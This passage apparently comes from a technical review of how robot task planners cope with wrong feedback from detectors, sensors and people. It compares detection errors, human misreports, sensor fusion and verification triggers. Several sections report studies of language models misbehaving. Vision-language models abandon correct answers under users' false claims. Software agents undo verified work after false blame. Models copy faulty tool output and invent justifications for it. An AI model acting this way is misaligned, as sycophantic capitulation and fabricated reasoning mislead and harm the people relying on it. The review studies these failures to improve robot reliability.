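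The models refused far less often when only one object was missing, which is the more likely situation after a detector error. The scene still looks suitable for the task, so a planner may work around the missing object without reporting it. A planner with a low hallucination score may therefore still handle a missed object unsafely. A name check would pass the shower plan because the shower is on the list.

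### Which description helps the planner?

A planner that accepts images could in principle check the text against the picture. Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on a small scale with three VLMs and the distractor prompts, using the simulator's own accurate list as the text. The models mentioned 32% to 47% of the absent objects when given only an image, 30% to 41% when given only text, and 24% to 36% when given both.

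Hu and colleagues tested text from less reliable sources. In the simulator where they also corrupted a success detector's verdicts, they gave the planner images alone or images with one of three kinds of text. In the first, a VLM described the task-relevant objects and what the robot was doing from the image. In the second, a VLM first drew boxes around the objects, and the description used those boxes. In the third, the description used the simulator's record of which objects were touching. The controller, memory and eight-second timer stayed the same.

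| What the planner received | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Images and a VLM's description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| Images and a description based on boxes | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| Images and a description based on contact data | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |

Adding a plain description of the scene didn't help. With 1,000 trials in each condition, the 3-point drop on long tasks could be chance, but the 6-point drop on indirect instructions is too large to be. A likely reason is that the description came from images the planner already had, so it added no evidence, and any misreading of them appeared in the prompt as fact.

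Boxes raised success on long tasks by 9 points over images alone, and contact data raised it by 13.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that text helps because VLMs tend to ignore images as tasks get harder, but the content of the text evidently mattered too, since the plain description was also text. Contact data is especially useful because it distinguishes positions that can look the same on camera. An apple just in front of the gripper can look grasped from one angle, but if the apple is touching the gripper and not the table, the robot is holding it.

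The study didn't measure how many statements in each description were true, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fewer errors and how much from more detail. A real robot has no simulator to list its contacts, so the box version is a better guide to what cameras alone can provide.

### Planning from a detected scene

Chang and colleagues at Meta measured the effect of perception errors more directly. They simulated a robot working with a simulated human partner on household tasks, such as clearing dishes from a room. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model planned from a scene graph. In one version the graph came from the simulator, and in the other the system built it from colour and depth camera images. Both versions used the same learned skills.

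| Source of the scene graph | Tasks completed | Task conditions met | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 57% | 76% | 6,495 |
| Cameras | 30% | 56% | 12,491 |

Planning from detected scenes nearly halved the success rate and nearly doubled the number of steps. Replacing perfect skills with learned ones lowered success less, from 73% to 57%.

The planner in this study could only choose actions on objects in its graph, so it couldn't invent an apple as the models in *HEAL* did. It could still act on an apple that perception had wrongly added to the graph. The large drop therefore points to errors in the graph and the planner's inability to correct them. Chang and colleagues mention shelves labelled as tables, and a living-room table that the graph placed in a bedroom. Such errors can spoil several steps, because every object meant for the table may go to the wrong place. Chang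 and colleagues don't give separate rates for phantom objects, missed objects and wrong positions. They note that a VLM might recover better than their text-only planner.

A trial with a real robot gives some examples. Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning*, ran ten household tasks on Toyota's Human Support Robot. The language model produced a valid plan for all ten, but the robot fully completed only six. They describe three of the other four:

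- The robot had to fetch a bottle of green tea. Under the room's lighting, SAM 3 found no bottle, although the bottle was there, and the task stopped before the grasp.
- The robot had to guide a person identified by shirt colour. The person stayed in view, but the robot didn't identify them within its 30-second limit.
- The robot had to follow a person who was waving. Errors in its estimate of its own position had built up, so it stopped away from its goal and began the next step from the wrong place.

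In the third case, the false picture is of the robot's own location, so the robot would act in the wrong place even if every object in the room had the right label.

Sim and colleagues acknowledge that ten trials are too few to estimate how common these failures are, but the trial shows that a valid plan can fail because of perception alone. They warn that the planner can't inspect such failures and may repeat them under the same conditions. They suggest that when the robot detects nothing, it should try another location instead of ending the task. This could help with the green tea if the new location gave the camera a different view of the bottle, but not if the robot just searched the next table.

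### Errors that disappear and errors that stay

Swoboda and Geffner (2026), in *REAP*, tested which errors a robot can correct by looking again and making a new plan. They simulated a robot arm that moves cylinders around a table to reach a target. A neural network guides the search for a plan, using a description of which cells in a 10-by-7 grid are occupied. The system uses no language model.

The robot faced three kinds of disturbance. Occupancy errors gave some cells the wrong status when the robot observed the table. Grasp failures made the robot miss a cylinder. Placement drift left each cylinder slightly away from where the robot meant to put it. When the observed state differed from the expected one, the system could make one new plan.

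| Disturbance | Size | Finished without a new plan | Succeeded after one new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy error, per cell | 1% | 87% | 100% |
| Occupancy error, per cell | 5% | 81% | 100% |
| Grasp failure | 2% | 90% | 100% |
| Grasp failure | 10% | 75% | 92% |
| Placement drift | 2 mm | 85% | 55% |
| Placement drift | 5 mm | 72% | 15% |
| Placement drift | 10 mm | 52% | 7% |

The last column covers only the runs that needed a new plan. A simpler version of the system, which committed to its first choice at each step instead of searching, showed the same pattern. With one new plan, it recovered 91% to 97% of its runs after occupancy errors, but only 19% with 5 mm of drift and 8% with 10 mm.

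In this test, the next observation is likely to correct an occupancy error, but drift persists. A cylinder 5 mm from the centre of its cell may block the gripper, but the grid can only record that the cell is occupied, so the new plan starts from the same description and often runs into the same problem. Swoboda and Geffner conclude that the robot would need a description with exact positions, or a check of each movement against the observed scene.

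A text description can have the same limitation. "The apple is in the drawer" is true whether the apple is at the back or sticks out far enough to stop the drawer from closing. If the description omits how far the apple sticks out, the planner may keep instructing the robot to close the drawer.

The high recovery rate for occupancy errors depends on the errors being independent, but a real detector's errors can be correlated. If SAM 3 misses the green tea because of the lighting, it will probably miss it again in a second image taken from the same position. A table labeled as a shelf in the scene graph may keep that label for the rest of the task. These are detection errors, like the wrong cells in the grid, but they affect the planner more like drift does. A new plan won't fix them unless the robot first changes the view, the lighting or the way it describes the scene.

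## What happens when a person's report is wrong?

A person can often find out what the robot can't, for example by looking behind the cereal box. But people make mistakes too, and a planner that accepts every report will act on those mistakes. There is little direct evidence of how much harm this does. The closest experiments use scripted speakers in simulation, and studies with real people mostly measure how much human help improves the results.

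### Four ways people give feedback

| What the person does | An honest mistake | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the robot's question | The cereal box blocks their view, so they say there is no apple on the counter | Search elsewhere |
| Corrects the plan | They face the robot and say "the left drawer", meaning their own left | Open the wrong drawer |
| Describes the scene | They remember putting the apple in the drawer, but someone has since taken it out | Report the task as done |
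| Presses a button when something looks wrong | They press late, when the robot is already on the next step | Redo a step that worked |

*Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) lists similar mistakes in directions given to robots, such as swapping left and right, confusing two rooms or misremembering where an object is. *I2EDL* (2024) points out that most navigation benchmarks contain only correct instructions.

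Many systems also don't check what a person says. A robot usually asks because it lacks evidence of its own, so it has little to compare the answer with. The prompt in Inner Monologue included an example of the robot accepting a person's statement over its own record.

*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) turned spoken-style corrections into changes to the score that a robot arm's motion planner minimises. When the planner had failed, one correction led to success in 81% of cases, and a second raised this to 93%. The system applies corrections without checking whether they are sensible, and a constraint such as "stay away from the bottle" is permanent. If the scene contains two identical objects, the system plots paths to both.

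In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a remote operator steers the robot out of a failure and then describes the outcome in words, which the language model uses to update its plan. If the operator reported that the apple was in the drawer when it had actually rolled behind the drawer, the new plan would wrongly assume that this step had succeeded.

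### How often people misjudge a robot

People are good at judging whether a robot succeeded when conditions are good. For *PROVE* (2026), an annotator judged attempts by simulated robots, using a fixed definition of success, several camera views and a full replay when needed. A second annotator gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 1,000 attempts. If both were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each was wrong about 2.4% of the time. Any mistakes they shared would count as agreement, so the 95.4% figure would not reveal them.

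Longer recordings are harder to judge. *RoboGaze* (2026) had two people mark failures in each of 914 computer-generated robot videos. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on whether a video contained a failure fell from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for clips over 80 seconds. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators chose the better of two robot videos and were unanimous about 79% of the time. They were also judging how smoothly the robot moved, which is more a matter of taste than whether the apple is in the drawer.

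These annotators could concentrate on the recordings, while someone at home may only glance at the robot. *HARPS* (2021) tested people under more pressure. Its 36 participants watched camera feeds and helped a simulated drone find a moving target by answering questions such as whether the target was north of the farm. On average they answered 57% of the questions, and some said it was hard to notice a question and reply in time. One participant marked the target in the wrong area, but the mark was close enough to send the drone in a useful direction, and the drone caught the target.

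Despite such errors, the drone caught the target more often with human help. It succeeded in fewer than half of its runs when working alone and in 78% to 97% when working with a person, depending on how the two could communicate. Its planner allowed for wrong answers by giving each answer limited weight.

### What a button press leaves out

*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) tested a very simple form of human feedback. A robot waiter took orders and fetched items, and customers could press a button on a tablet if the robot made a mistake. The press signalled to the planner only that "something failed". GPT-4o then received the order and the list of completed skills, and had to work out what went wrong and what to do next.

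The robot completed 21 of 38 tasks (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. Eight of those 43 successes followed a press. Without those eight, the second group would still have completed 35 of 50 tasks (70%), so about half of the improvement has some other cause. The two groups had different participants, and chance may also have contributed.

People pressed the button in eight tasks, and the robot recovered in all eight. Another seven tasks failed, apparently without a press, so people signalled only about half of the failures. Terashima and colleagues report that some customers didn't notice the mistake and that others, especially children, tended not to press the button even when the robot failed. The planner can't distinguish these unreported failures from successes, because it receives no press in either case. The customers were watching closely at an event, and people busy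 with something else would probably miss more failures.

The study reports no presses after a correct step. But only 35 tasks went well unaided, so the true rate of such false alarms could be as high as 8%. The study doesn't measure late presses, although younger users struggled to judge when to step in. A late press could easily mislead the planner, because the signal doesn't show which step was wrong. If the kitchen robot picks up a tomato by mistake and the person presses only after it has closed the drawer, the planner might conclude that the drawer should have stayed open.

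### False reports in simulated robot tasks

*Knowing When to Yield* gives the most direct comparison of true and false corrections, using simulated households that exist only as text. At each of 162 starting points, a scripted user made either a true or a false claim about where an object was. A robot that always accepted the claim was right half the time by design, while one that always looked first was right every time, because the simulator lists everything in a place once the robot inspects it.

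False claims did little lasting harm. Every policy completed every task, since a planner that went to the wrong cabinet kept searching. On one set of tasks, a policy that chose between looking and asking a perfectly reliable speaker took about as much effort as one that believed every claim and recovered from the false ones. A false claim would matter more if the robot were about to throw something away.

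The study weighs the cost of looking against the cost of a wrong decision. If a claim is true with probability π and a wrong decision costs C, the expected cost of deciding without more information is

C × min(π, 1 − π)

The robot should look first if looking costs less than asking and less than the expected cost of accepting the claim. In the main experiment, C was 6 and each action cost 1. Accepting a claim that is equally likely to be true or false has an expected cost of 3, so walking to a drawer and opening it is worth the two actions. If the claim is 90% likely to be true, the expected cost falls to 0.6 and the robot should accept it.

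Knowing where objects usually are therefore saves some checks. A policy that estimated π from data on these usual locations made 4 wrong decisions in 308 scenarios, while one that relied on the data alone, without looking or asking, made 32.

Asking the same person again may not help. At the study's middle reliability setting, each question adds a penalty of 1.75, the speaker gives a usable answer 70% of the time, and 90% of those answers are right. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, asking has an expected total penalty of 3.07, slightly worse than guessing. When speakers could be wrong, a policy that assumed they never were made wrong final decisions in 7.6% of scenarios.

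A planner can also turn a true answer into a false one by misreading it. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) had VLMs diagnose failures of a simulated robot arm. A scripted person named the right cause 80% of the time, gave a vague reply 15% of the time and was wrong 5%. Four models that asked for help then chose the right cause in 70% to 81% of cases, so their accuracy largely matched the person's.

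The scripted answers used nearly the same words as the list of possible causes. When Pathak and Krishna reworded them as everyday remarks, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano, but stayed about the same for the other two models. In one case, the remark "only half of it is visible" led a model to conclude that the robot had the wrong name for the object.

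Correcting a false instruction may not be enough if the robot has already acted on it. *RoboThink* (2026) reports that after three short stretches of movement towards the wrong task, a trained robot controller completed the corrected task 7% of the time. When the robot retraced its movements before attempting the corrected task, success rose to at least 91%. In another simulated test, where the instruction swapped two objects, rewriting the instruction and undoing the movements raised success from 52% to 88%, but undoing them later helped less.

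Systems that learn from many corrections can tolerate a fair number of wrong ones. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), instructions still helped a robot learn when up to 30% of them were wrong. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), scrambling half of the corrections that a program gave a text planner reduced the planner's success rate from 55% to 35%. Correct examples can presumably make up for some of the wrong ones, but a robot that gets a single false answer about the apple has no correct answers to offset it.

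### Models that give in to a wrong user

The evidence that VLMs accept false claims that contradict an image comes from question answering. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly about clocks, medical images, mathematical figures and photographs of people, and asked them again with a user asserting a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model switched to that answer.

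| Model | Plain statement | Confident statement | Average of five kinds of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79% | 18% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 14% | 40% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53% | 25% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 10% | 17% |

A false claim swayed every model more when it was stated plainly than when it was stated confidently. This matters for robots because people tend to make plain statements, such as "The apple is in the drawer." These results come from prompts that contained both the question and the false claim. When the claim came after the model had answered, Grok's average fell to 11% but Claude's rose to 51%.

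In *GuessBench* (2025), users told VLMs that a correct answer was wrong. The models changed their answers most often when the user suggested no alternative. A button press doesn't suggest an alternative either, so a mistaken press could well make a planner abandon a correct step, though the waiter study didn't test this. A question can also contain a false assumption, such as "What colour is the apple in the drawer?" when the drawer is empty. *NoisyEQA* (2024) found that such assumptions lowered the accuracy of agents answering questions about their surroundings.

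Software agents can damage correct work when a person wrongly reports that it failed. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models finished, correct work and then blamed that work for a later problem. The agents had evidence supporting the work but couldn't access the facts that would have disproved the accusation. They damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in 60% with MiniMax-M2.7. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that a website had no replacement security certificate but still removed the one in use.

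Some of the accusations simulate ones from malicious users, but an honest colleague could make the same ones. In two models, damage fell from 42% to 13% of runs when agents had to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. Mao and colleagues didn't test how often this rule would block a justified correction.

### When the person and the sensors disagree

One simple policy is to always defer to the person. This makes sense when the person has the better view, and careful human judgments seem more reliable than those of current VLMs. The other is to let the sensors overrule the person, which makes sense when the robot has just inspected the place in question or can measure something people can't see.

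The better choice depends on how accurate each source is on the question at hand. Suppose the person is right with probability h and the sensor with probability s, both answer yes or no, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)s]

The accuracies below are illustrative, although 77% is close to the best average score in FailBench.

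| Person's accuracy | Sensor's accuracy | Chance that the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% (camera) | 85% |
| 80% | 77% (camera) | 54% |
| 95% | 98% (gripper sensor) | 28% |

If a robot always trusted its camera over a careful person, it would therefore usually be wrong when the two disagreed. If it trusted a good gripper sensor instead, it would usually be right about whether it was holding the apple. Pathak and Krishna found a similar contrast between sensors. A program trained on force and gripper readings identified why an object had slipped 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best program using images. They didn't test whether human observers could do better than the camera. The planner must also be able to use the force and gripper readings. Given a text summary of them, the best of the six VLMs was right only 54% of the time.

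Even exact measurements can lead to the wrong verdict if the rule for success is poor. *PROVE* examined 8,677 simulated attempts on which the simulator's built-in success rule and a separate automatic evaluator gave different verdicts. Human annotators, who saw neither verdict, disagreed with the built-in rule on 95% of these attempts.

A robot also can't use its sensors to overrule a person about what that person wants. If someone says that the apple is in the drawer, the robot can check with its camera. But seeing the apple there doesn't make the person wrong if they say they would rather have it on the counter.

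## Can one source of feedback catch another's mistake?

Two of the robot's own sensors can disagree, just as a person and a sensor can. Suppose the kitchen robot has just tried to pick up the apple. A camera model reports that the gripper is holding it, but the gripper's own reading is "empty" because the fingers have closed almost completely. The planner has to estimate how likely it is that the robot has the apple.

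### Combining two readings

Say the chance of a successful pick was 0.5 before either report arrived. The other numbers needed are how often each source gives its report when the robot has the apple and when it doesn't. These are illustrative:

| Report | Probability if the apple is in the gripper | Probability if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Camera model: "held" | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Gripper reading: "empty" | 0.10 | 0.90 |

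Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability after the camera's report:

P(held) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70

This result is then the starting point for the gripper reading:

P(held) = (0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.21

The robot probably doesn't have the apple. The camera's "held" report multiplies the odds that it does by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while the gripper's "empty" reading divides them by 9. The camera's report is weak evidence because the model also reports "held" after 40% of failed picks. That error rate isn't unusually high, since Gemini-2.5-Flash judged 54% of failed picks successful in the simulated videos that Saurabh and colleagues used. If the gripper reading had also been "held", the probability that the robot had the apple would have risen to 0.96.

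### When both sources make the same mistake

Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the two sources' errors are independent. Two cameras behind the same robot arm don't meet this condition, because if the arm blocks one camera's view of the fingers, it may well block the other's too.

Suppose two cameras each have the error rates in the table, and both report "held". If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong after a failed pick is

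P(both report "held" given a failed pick) = 0.40² + ρ × 0.40 × 0.60

With the same correlation after successful picks, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both cameras wrong after a failed pick | P(held) after two "held" reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.70 |

In the last row, the second camera adds nothing. A planner that assumed independence would still raise its estimate to 0.85.

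Repeated pictures from one camera can mislead a planner more than a single picture. If the planner treats three "held" reports from the same blocked camera as independent, they multiply the odds that the object is held by about 13. That outweighs the gripper's factor of 9 against it and raises the probability from 0.21 to 0.60, although the second and third pictures contained no new information.

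Using one model for two jobs creates a similar problem. The VLM in *A Pragmatist Robot* both plans and judges the results. If such a model mistakes a red ball for an apple when it plans the grasp, it may make the same mistake when it checks the gripper. Different models can also share errors, which is why the majority vote tested by Navasardyan and colleagues gained so little. In Pathak and Krishna's study, disagreement between one model's repeated answers didn't help to identify the failures it had misdiagnosed.

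The most useful second source of feedback is one that fails for different reasons than the first. A shadow can cause errors in the feedback from every camera in the room, but it doesn't affect a gripper sensor.

### Letting the gripper decide when to look

Gripper readings are a form of proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own body, which also includes joint positions and motor force. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) uses proprioception to choose when a VLM should check the robot's work. In the paper's simulated household tasks, a conventional motion planner drives the robot between places and a VLA handles the objects. The robot drives on when the VLM reports that the handling is finished, so it can leave the object behind if that report is wrong.

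The system sends the VLM an image and a description of the required state only after the gripper has acted, not at regular intervals. For a pick, it waits until the gripper closes and stops with its fingers still apart, which suggests that something is between them. For a placement, it waits until the gripper releases the object.

In one example, the robot had to pick up a trash can. A check at a fixed time gave the VLM all three camera views. The can was visible from the head camera, and the VLM reported success although the gripper hadn't closed. With the trigger, the check came 120 simulation steps (about four seconds) later, after the gripper had closed. The VLM was given the view from the camera on that gripper's wrist, and its verdict was correct.

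Choe and colleagues compared the trigger with a check every ten seconds on 12 tasks, using ten starting arrangements per task. Each score is the average share of a task's goal conditions that the robot had met by the end.

| Task | VLA alone | Check every 10 seconds | Triggered check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Bringing water | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Putting shoes on a rack | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
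| Tidying a bedroom | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Replacing the trigger with regular checks cut the average score by 47%, which left the system barely ahead of the VLA alone. On the trash and shoe tasks, the robot did worse with regular checks than with neither a checker nor a motion planner. Some checks stopped the VLA too early, while others missed a finished step and left the VLA in control. In the trash can example, the trigger changed the camera view as well as the timing, so part of the gain may come from the better view.

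A trigger can't identify the object. If the fingers closed on a tomato or the drawer handle instead, they would also stop before fully closing, and the VLM would have to detect the mistake. If the object is very thin, the fingers might close so far that the trigger never fires. The VLA would then keep running until it timed out, and the system would mark the step as failed and go on to the next one.

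### A second camera view

A second camera can show what the first one can't, such as the gap between the gripper and an apple that seems to be inside it. *Seeing Across Views* (2025), a benchmark of spatial questions about robot scenes, names depth cues and hidden objects as the main reasons to use several views.

But the model has to use the view that contains the evidence. The VLM in the trash can example gave the wrong answer even though it had the wrist view along with the two others. Gemma made a similar mistake in FailBench, where it reported grapes as grasped although two views showed them on the table. For a question about the gripper, sending only the wrist image may work better than sending all the images.

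A camera in a new position also needs its own test. Pathak and Krishna trained a program to identify from images why a simulated robot had failed to place an object. It was right 99.8% of the time from familiar camera angles but only 60.5% from new ones. One of the causes it had to identify was that the container had moved, and it had learned where the container usually appeared in the picture.

Multiple cameras don't help when an object has moved out of view of all of them. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation*, tested a VLM that compared images from before and after each small operation on real robots. People interfered by removing or moving objects or by undoing finished steps, and in one task they put an object out of a robot's reach. The VLM identified 90% to 100% of the resulting failures, depending on the task. In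 the task that involved several robots, it missed a failed placement after which the object had moved out of view.

Those detection rates don't include false alarms, and they cover disturbances that were mostly large and easy to see. In separate trials without deliberate interference, the full system completed 72 of 120 tasks (60%), and a version without the VLM check completed 29 of 60 (48%). Both versions completed a task with a drawer 70% of the time.

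### Checking each expected effect

A system can use a VLM to check each expected effect of a pick, as PLanAR does, instead of checking whether the pick worked. After a robot successfully picks up an apple from a counter, the gripper holds the apple, the gripper is not empty and the apple is not on the counter. If the pick fails, all three statements are false, so the VLM has to make three mistakes to miss the failure completely.

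If each check has a 40% error rate and the errors are independent, all three are wrong only 6% of the time (0.40³). But each extra check also adds a chance of a false complaint. If each check wrongly rejects a true effect 10% of the time, at least one of the three will do so after 27% of successful picks.

The three answers usually come from the same model and picture, so they aren't independent and tend to be right or wrong together. In PLanAR's tests, when GPT-5.2 misread the gripper holding the Oreos, it marked all three effects as missing. Asking separate questions still makes it easier to see what the model got wrong.

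An earlier system, *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), used separate checks to trace failures through a whole task. It turned camera images, sound and robot data into a written record, which GPT-4 read to decide whether the robot had achieved each subgoal. When GPT-4 found a failed subgoal, it received the detailed record up to that point and had to explain the cause. It correctly explained 88.4% of failed actions in simulation this way, compared with 46.5% when asked a single open question about the whole record. Those tests used the simulator's perfect object detection, so they show that separate checks help a model reason about a record, but not whether they improve its perception.

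Choe and colleagues instead made fewer checks. When a robot has to pick up a can and drop it in the trash, the VLM checks only that the can is in the trash before the robot drives away. It doesn't have to judge the grasp, which is harder to see. The required state also describes the scene ("the can is in the trash") rather than the action ("the robot placed the can"), because one picture can show where the can is but not how it got there. Checking only the final state works when that state depends on all the earlier steps. A drawer can be shut without the apple inside, so the robot should check for the apple before shutting it.

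### Sound and force

Sound can reveal that a robot has dropped something even when no camera is pointing at the floor. In one simulated example from REFLECT, the robot dropped a pot on its way to the stove. The record included the sound of something falling at 36 seconds, eight seconds before the robot tried to put the missing pot on the burner. GPT-4 could therefore trace the failed placement back to the drop.

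Liu and colleagues also used 30 recordings of failures on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
| Failed actions correctly explained | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Failed actions located at the right time | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Faulty plans correctly explained | 11 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Sound helped with physical failures, although the system explained only three more cases with it. As expected, it didn't help with faulty plans. Every recording contained a failure, so the test can't measure how often ordinary kitchen noise would cause a false alarm. The system matched each sound to the closest entry in a fixed list, so it could record a spoon dropped outside the robot's workspace as a falling object. It might miss an apple that landed on a towel.

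In a simulated study, Pathak and Krishna found that force readings were far more informative than images about why an object slipped. Images were 91% accurate at showing why the robot couldn't find an object. The causes were an obstacle, an empty table or dim light, which are all visible before the arm moves. Part of this contrast comes from the experiment's design, because the simulator didn't show differences in weight, friction or grip strength visually.

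Giving a model camera frames as well as force readings doesn't always help. With a ten-line text summary of the force readings, Qwen2.5-VL identified the cause of 10 of 35 slips, and adding camera frames raised this to 18. Llama 3.2 identified 19 with the text alone and 11 with frames added. An engineer therefore has to test the combination on the model that will use it.

### When joint data misses a failure

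Proprioception can also need checking. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot transferring a cube and inserting a peg. Small changes in the objects' positions and friction made some attempts fail. Of the attempts that a simple check based only on proprioception reported as successes, 47.6% of the transfers and 31.8% of the insertions had failed.

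These were all false successes. The percentages give the share of success reports that were wrong, whereas the rate *a* used earlier is the share of failures that the check reported as successes. Bedi kept only attempts with a success report, so *a* can't be calculated from the results.

Bedi next trained two programs to find the false successes. One used the speeds of the arm joints, and the other used the object's position and size in the final camera image.

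| Task | Evidence | False successes caught | True successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint speeds | 97% | 98% |
| Cube transfer | Final image | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joint speeds | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 94% | 99% |

For the insertions, these rates imply that about 17% of the remaining success reports would be wrong after the joint check, compared with 3% after the image check. The joint check probably missed more because it used the same kind of data as the original check.

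Even the joint program's results overstate how well it would work on a real robot. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the program relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which ordinary sensor noise would hide. The image program's task was also easy, because it could find the object by its colour in a known scene. That probably explains why it did well on insertion while the general VLMs in FailBench did poorly on assembly.

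Movement data and images can also do different jobs. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings after the robot had finished. It used changes in gripper and arm movement to select the important moments, and fixed rules turned the movements into short text descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then received the text and images from those moments. In one recording, the gripper opened too early at 13.7 seconds, but the resulting spill became visible only at 16.4 seconds.

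Removing each source in turn gave these results on short recordings:

| Evidence | Start of failure located within half a second | Type of failure identified | Success or failure judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and robot sensors | 71% | 73% | 99% |
| Images only | 31% | 57% | 98% |
| Robot sensors only | 24% | 15% | 90% |

The images were needed to tell what had happened. The sensors mainly helped to show when the failure began, but neither source was much use for this alone. The sensors hardly affected the basic verdict on these recordings, because images alone were already 98% accurate.

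On 100 longer recordings, Gemini with ordinary video correctly judged success or failure 67% of the time. Adding the raw sensor numbers raised this only to 68%, while the full ProTracer method reached 87%. But Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 scored 88% from video alone, so a model trained for robot work may be able to judge success or failure without the extra data.

### Can the planner notice that feedback is implausible?

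The planner itself might notice that a report can't be right. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested this first with a broken calculator. Five language models had to solve arithmetic problems using calculator results with a wrong digit, size or sign. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the problems without the calculator but 23% with it, and GPT-4 fell from 90% to 76%. The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

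The second experiment was closer to robotics. In 214 cases from ALFRED, a simulation of household tasks, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received a picture, the task and an object detector's output. They had to reject the output if it contained a mistake that mattered to the task, such as a tomato labelled as an apple, and accept it if any mistakes were harmless.

The two models scored between 56 and 69 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. These scores are modest. If half of the outputs deserved rejection and F1 measured how well the models found them, a program that rejected everything would score 67. Both models rejected many acceptable outputs and did especially badly when the detector had made no mistakes, so a planner like this would often question a correct list.

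The warning that had helped with arithmetic changed these scores by at most one point. This is probably because a model can work out a sum for itself, but can check an object detector only against its own reading of the same picture.

The task record can provide another check. In one of the example prompts from Sun and colleagues, the robot had already picked up an apple and was supposed to cook it. The detector listed a counter but no apple, because the apple's score had fallen below the threshold. An apple picked up and not released should still be in the gripper, so a simple program could flag this conflict, but it couldn't determine which source was wrong. If the earlier pick had failed but was recorded as a success, the detector's list may be correct and the task record wrong.

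These models are now old, but newer tests mostly measure something different. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes cases in which an agent's last action changed nothing. The agent gets two points for explicitly recognising this and adjusting, one for responding appropriately without mentioning it, and none for continuing as if the action had worked. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that robot agents often replanned after a failed action, such as trying to pick up one object while holding another. But sometimes the model wrongly concluded that it had recovered, which led to further failures.

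In those situations, the agent has accurate evidence and has to take it into account, which is easier than recognizing that a report is wrong. The FEIJOA test is closer to the case of a wrong report, and its planner accepted fewer failed steps once it also received a separate VLM's verdict. For now, it seems safer to have a separate component do the checking than to rely on the planner to question what it receives.

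### Extra alarms and delay

A second check can lower one error rate while raising the other. Suppose the robot makes 100 picks and 80 succeed. With the camera and gripper from the start of this section, and independent errors, the results depend on how the system combines the two reports:

| Rule for reporting success | Failed picks reported as successes | Successful picks reported as failures |
|---|---|---|
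| Camera reports "held" | 8 | 4 |
| Gripper reading is "held" | 2 | 8 |
| Both must report "held" | 1 | 12 |
| Either may report "held" | 9 | Fewer than 1 |

Requiring both reports removes almost all the false successes but produces three times as many phantom failures as the camera alone. This is worthwhile if the robot's next step is to lock the apple in a drawer and leave the room, but not if every needless retry opens the gripper and drops the apple. The trigger used by Choe and colleagues works much like the rule in the third row, because a success needs both a gripper event and a "yes" from the VLM. It saves time by checking the gripper first.

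More thorough checks take longer. An analysis by Dong and colleagues takes 40 to 60 seconds and costs about $0.09 per recording, which is acceptable for finding out later what went wrong but too slow to run after every grasp. They also tested three detectors that can raise an alarm while the robot is working. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detectors caught only 35% to 45% of failures, and one raised false alarms in 20% of the successful test runs.

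Whether an extra reading is worth its cost depends on how much it improves the robot's decision. Pathak and Krishna count a correct repair as 1 unit, a wrong repair as 11 and a look at the force data as 0.5. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected cost of acting on it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

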